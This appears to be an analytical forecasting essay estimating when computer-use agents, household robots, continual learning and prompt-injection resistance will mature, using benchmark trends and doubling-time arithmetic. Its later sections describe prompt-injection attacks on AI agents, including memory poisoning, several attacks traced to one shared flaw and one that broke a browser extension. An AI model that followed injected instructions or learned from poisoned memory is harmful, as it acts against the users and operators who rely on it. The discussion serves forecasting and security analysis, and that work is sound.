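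The main bottleneck in computer use has already changed. Inaccurate mouse clicks caused most failures on the first version of OSWorld. According to *OSWorld2.0*, agents now rarely fail at basic clicking or coding, but they lose track of constraints, miss information that arrives during the task, guess instead of asking the user, and fail to check their work. A forecast based on clicking errors would have correctly predicted better clicking but overestimated progress on whole tasks. METR likewise expects the date when AI automates its own research, or the wider economy, to depend on progress in the last skills to be automated.

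### Readiness levels

NASA developed technology readiness levels in the 1970s to judge whether equipment was ready for a space mission. The scale now runs from 1 to 9. At level 1, researchers have observed the basic principle. At level 4, the main parts work together in a laboratory. At level 6, a prototype works in realistic conditions, and at level 9, the finished system has worked in actual use. The five stages that Rivière and Denain use for robots, from "early research" to "production", serve the same purpose.

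A readiness level applies to a task in a particular setting. DYNA's robots folded more than 200,000 towels for ten commercial clients in three months, and 99% met the required standard. That is a high level of readiness for folding towels in a commercial laundry, but not for folding a family's clothes. Going from level 4 to level 6 requires transfer to new settings, and many robots that do well in their own laboratory fail at this step.

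Readiness levels rank technologies but don't predict when they will advance, because the step from level 4 to level 5 may take longer than all the earlier steps together. They do show whether a forecast is about a laboratory demonstration or everyday use.

### The nine questions

| Question | Answer that favours a solution | Support for relying on it |
|---|---|---|
| Is there a measure that resists gaming, and does it show a trend? | A steady trend over many years | Strong for costs, moderate for AI benchmarks |
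| How many doublings remain, and how uncertain is the rate? | A date within ten years even at half the rate | Strong, if the trend holds |
| Is the obstacle a proven limit, or does a working example exist in nature? | A working example | Strong on what is possible, none on dates |
| Are attempts cheap to make and check? | Yes | Moderate, since slow checking may only delay progress |
| Does the problem shrink as computation and data grow? | Yes, over a wide range | Moderate for language models, weak for robots |
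| Has anyone shown transfer? | Yes, in tests by outsiders | Strong as a warning, weak on dates |
| Are there several independent routes? | Yes | Weak, based on probability theory more than on past forecasts |
| Does an opponent adapt? | No | Strong in computer security |
| Can people avoid the obstacle by changing the task or the surroundings? | Yes | Moderate, based on cases chosen with hindsight |

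Counting the favourable answers would be a mistake, because the questions overlap and differ in importance. A proven limit rules out a solution, however good the other answers are, unless people can change the task. Extending a steady trend gives a date. Attempts that take little time or money, growing data and several possible approaches are reasons to expect the trend to continue, or a stalled problem to start moving. If an opponent adapts, a falling failure rate on a fixed test gives no reliable date.

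The choice of measure can matter more than any later step. The second version of OSWorld has 108 tasks, which take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. Epoch AI's *OSWorld 2.0* explains that graders check many points in each task, so developers can report either the average share of points an agent passes or the share of tasks in which it passes every point. On the first, more generous measure, OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on the tasks that need no internet access. If each task had ten points and the agent passed each one independently 72.6% of the time, it would complete only about 4% of tasks in full. In practice, passes and failures tend to cluster in the same tasks, so the true figure is probably much higher. Still, employers need tasks completed in full, and that measure is harder to inflate.

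The question about computation and data is hard to answer for robots because, as ameliakmichael points out, robotics has no standard scaling laws, the formulas that relate a model's performance to the data and computing power used to train it.

Having several routes to a solution helps less when they all depend on the same unsolved problem. Three independent routes that each have a 30% chance of success give a 66% chance that at least one will work. Suppose instead that all three need a better robot hand, which has a 50% chance of arriving, and that each has an independent 60% chance of success if it arrives. Each route still has a 30% chance overall, but the chance that at least one works falls to 47%.

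### Working out an arrival date

A system that must improve 50-fold to reach its target needs about 5.6 doublings (log₂ 50). That takes about two years at one doubling every four months, the rate METR measured for software tasks, and over nine years at 0.6 doublings a year, METR's estimate for Tesla's driving software.

| Rate | 10-fold shortfall | 50-fold shortfall | 1,000-fold shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
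| One doubling every 4 months | 1.1 years | 1.9 years | 3.3 years |
| One doubling every 7 months | 1.9 years | 3.3 years | 5.8 years |
| 0.6 doublings a year | 5.5 years | 9.4 years | 16.6 years |
| One doubling every 5 years | 17 years | 28 years | 50 years |

These dates assume a constant doubling time. If each doubling instead takes 20% longer than the one before, the 50-fold gap takes 3.0 years to close when the first doubling takes four months, and 15 years when it takes 20 months. If each doubling takes 20% less time than the one before, the gap takes 1.2 and 6.0 years to close. The faster field closes the gap within ten years in every case, but the slower field takes longer than that if each doubling takes 20% longer than the last.

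When a problem has no measured rate of progress, a forecaster can calculate the rate needed and compare it with those of other technologies. For example, closing a 50-fold gap in ten years requires improvement of 48% a year. Singh and colleagues estimate from patents that no more than about one technology in nine improves that fast. This is a reason to doubt that an ordinary technology will close such a gap, but a weaker reason if the problem depends mainly on software.

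### The questions applied to four problems

| Question | Computer use | Household manipulation | Continual learning | Full resistance to prompt injection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measure and trend | Good measure, fast trend | No long series | Good measure, a few months of data | Many measures, but attacks change |
| Doublings or halvings left | About 6 | 3 to 6, at an unknown rate | Cannot be calculated | Infinitely many |
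| Limit or natural example | People do it | People do it | People and animals do it | No proof of a limit; people can be fooled too |
| Cheap attempts | Mostly | No | In games, but not in most jobs | For attackers |
| Shrinks with computation and data | Yes | Yes for folding, unclear for the rest | Newer models learn better | Not reliably |
| Transfer | Partial | To new homes, less to new chores | Not shown between games | Poor against new attacks |
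| Independent routes | Several | Several for software, few for hands | Several | Few |
| Adapting opponent | Only through prompt injection | Not normally | Only through planted memories | Yes |
| Can be avoided | Often | Partly | Largely, with notes | Largely, by restricting the agent |

The verdicts below give probabilities for the end of 2036. They are judgements based on these answers, not the output of a formula.

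### Computer use by AI agents

A reasonable target is for an agent to complete 90% of OSWorld 2.0 tasks in full. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), by Snorkel AI, a data company that supported the benchmark, reports that the best system in the original paper completed 20.6%. On METR's software tasks, each doubling of the time horizon multiplies the odds of success by about 1.8. At that rate, going from 20.6% to 90% would take 5.9 doublings, because the odds must rise by a factor of 35, from 0.26 to 9. Those doublings would take 2.0 years at one every four months, 3.4 years at one every seven months, and 9.9 years at the rate for driving.

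OSWorld scores support the fastest of these rates. *OSWorld* reported in 2024 that the best model completed 12.24% of tasks. By June 2026, Claude Fable 5 scored 85.0% on a revised version, according to Labellerr's *Claude Fable 5 vs Mythos 5*. By the same conversion, this is a doubling about every four months, although part of the gain may come from the revision.

The conversion is the weakest part of the estimate because it comes from software tasks. If each doubling multiplied the odds by only 1.5, reaching 90% would take almost nine doublings, or about three years at the fastest rate and 15 at the slowest. Snorkel AI's *Computer Use* reports that leading agents complete almost none of the longest tasks, however many steps they are allowed. Speed is less of a problem, since GPT-6 Astra took about 40 minutes per task in OpenAI's simulations, compared with 75 for its predecessor.

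Agents can also avoid the screen in many jobs by exchanging data with programs directly. They have about a 95% chance of reaching the target by the end of 2036, most likely between 2028 and 2030.

The share of tasks fully completed at the end of 2027 should show which rate applies. Starting from 20.6% in September 2026, it would reach about 74% with a doubling every four months, 51% with a doubling every seven months, and 30% at the rate for driving. The newest agents were probably already above 20.6% by that September, so these projections are somewhat low. A result near 30%, especially if partial scores kept rising, would suggest that agents are getting better at individual steps without learning to keep track of the whole task.

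### General household manipulation

The target is a robot that completes 90% of ordinary chores in a home it has never seen, with no remote operator. Ticong reports that the best method scored 89.4% on RLBench, a set of controlled simulated tasks. On BEHAVIOR-1K, which covers 1,000 realistic household activities, the top team completed only 12.4%.

There is no long series of data from which to calculate a rate, but as a rough guide, robots' failure rates in folding laundry have halved about every 15 months. At that pace, cutting failures from 88% to 10% would take about four years, and to 1% about eight. At half the pace, it would take about eight and 16 years. The first halving alone would raise the success rate from 12% to 56%. Robots have advanced more on laundry than on most chores, so this rate is probably too optimistic for housework in general.

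The main reasons for optimism are that human hands show the task is possible and that researchers have several ways to approach it. Collecting more data may be enough, and general AI models may build better simulations. *Robot-Use Agents* describes another approach, in which a language model in a data centre controls many kinds of robot. It argues that existing machines could then gain new abilities through a software update, although slow responses and lower reliability remain problems and hackers might attack the connection. Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots* reports that Physical Intelligence completed 11 of Holson's 15 challenges within months, although he had expected them to take years.

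However, all these routes need a hand that is dexterous, sensitive and durable enough. Newman also lists problems that a better hand would not solve, such as finding an object in a crowded scene, changing a plan after a surprise and knowing how the owner likes things done.

The chance that someone will demonstrate such a robot by the end of 2036 is about 60%, though anything from 35% to 80% is defensible. A narrower robot that can fold laundry and clean with more than 90% reliability is more likely, at perhaps 85%, because its makers can leave out the hardest chores and use wheels instead of legs. Rivière and Denain think this narrower robot would find a large market even at about $20,000.

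The best evidence would be an independent test in dozens of unfamiliar homes, using chores absent from the training data and reporting results for each home. An 80% success rate on that test by 2030 would justify raising the estimate from 60% to about 85%. If ten times as much data improved folding but barely helped robots turn objects within the hand, the estimate should fall to about 30%, because the hand itself would then probably be the bottleneck.

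### Continual learning

On Epoch AI's board-game test, the best models went from no measurable learning in July 2026 to learning almost as much as people a few months later. We can't calculate a doubling time for this jump because it started from zero. It shows that progress on this bottleneck can be fast, but not how fast it will be in the future.

For many jobs, a model may need only good notes, without changes to its weights. OpenAI introduced an experimental feature with GPT-6 Astra that lets the model keep notes when its working context fills up and search the earlier text for details the notes left out. Developers can also retrain models more often or let them edit their own weights. These approaches are fairly independent, since better notes do not require a new training method.

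It is harder to test whether an agent can learn a real job than whether it can learn a game, because a job may give no clear score and a mistake may take months to appear. Lasting memory also creates a security problem, because an agent that learns from everything it reads can learn from an attacker. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) describes four attacks on AI agents in July 2026, one of which relied on "poisoned memory", harmful material in the information an agent keeps.

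There is about a 90% chance that, by the end of 2036, agents will learn most office jobs from experience about as well as a new employee does, if they are allowed to use notes. There is about a 70% chance that they will also retain the skill after the notes are deleted, without losing older abilities. The second estimate is much less certain, because companies have good reasons to keep the models' weights fixed and may not try very hard to achieve this.

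Longer tests would provide the most useful evidence. If a model kept learning over 100 sessions and what it learned helped it play a different game, both estimates should rise. If learning levelled off after ten sessions in every new model for several years, both should fall, because an employee accumulates experience for much longer than ten sessions.

### Full resistance to prompt injection

Full resistance would require an attack success rate of zero, which repeated halving never reaches, so a forecaster can choose a tolerable rate instead. In one test against Claude Opus 5, attackers succeeded 2.0% of the time within 15 attempts. Reducing that rate to one in a million would take 14.3 halvings, or about five years if the rate halves every four months and 14 years if it halves every year. Even then, the result would apply only to attacks similar to those in the test.

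Scores have improved. Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 had the lowest attack success rate yet on a Gray Swan benchmark. But Constantin describes four attacks that came from four research teams within ten days, and traces them all to the same flaw. One of the attacks broke Claude's browser extension.

More training data may not help either. In *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, Zorz (2026) reports that training on more attacks left agents easier to hijack. A large collection may contain the same attack thousands of times, so its size is a poor measure of how many different attacks it includes.

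No theorem rules out an agent that resists prompt injection, but there is no natural example of one, since fraudsters deceive people too. In a talk, Ariel Fogel of OWASP, a non-profit organisation for software security, called prompt injection an "unresolved problem" in the architecture of generative AI (Poireault, 2026, *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*). There is about a 5% chance that, by the end of 2036, a general-purpose agent will be able to read strangers' text and act freely while fully resisting prompt injection.

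People can largely avoid the problem by limiting what an agent may do. Such limits, together with better models, have about an 85% chance of making agents safe enough for most office work. The estimate for full resistance should rise if someone builds a model that keeps instructions and data in separate channels, and that model withstands years of well-paid attacks by people who know exactly how it works. A record low on another fixed benchmark should barely change the estimate.

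### Where the procedure fails

A new method can end a long stall without warning. Farmer and Lafond found several clear breaks in their cost trends, but these were too small and too rare to make forecasting useless. However, they studied only technologies that were already improving. For a problem with no trend, such as a robot's sense of touch, progress may require a break, and the nine questions can show only whether conditions favour one.

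AI's growing role in research could bring many dates forward. Cotra reports that Anthropic, in documents for its stock-market listing, said it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration. The threshold is roughly that AI has plausibly caused overall progress to run at twice the fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed much. If performance in a field doubled every two months instead of every four, a 50-fold gap would close in about 11 months instead of 23. Cotra warns that the effect could compound, in which case a simple extrapolation would imply superintelligence within a year. Progress on physical problems would speed up less. If faster design work sped up a nine-year robotics project by a factor of 1.37, the project would still take more than six years.

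A fall in investment would slow progress. If AI companies stopped raising their spending, the computing power for training would double every 1.7 years instead of every five months. If progress slowed in the same proportion, from a doubling every four months to one about every 16, a 50-fold gap would take more than seven years to close instead of two. This probably exaggerates the delay, because better algorithms would still help. Computer use could therefore still arrive within ten years, but household robots might not, because their makers need money for machines and data before they have much to sell.

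Governments and companies may also slow a technology deliberately, as California did in 2023 when it suspended the driverless permits of Waymo's rival Cruise. The nine questions concern what engineers can achieve, so the forecaster has to estimate separately whether anyone will slow or stop them. If a system has a 90% chance of working by a certain date and a 70% chance of being legal if it works, the chance that people can use it by then is 63%. A pause by one company has less effect if its rivals are only a few months behind and keep going.
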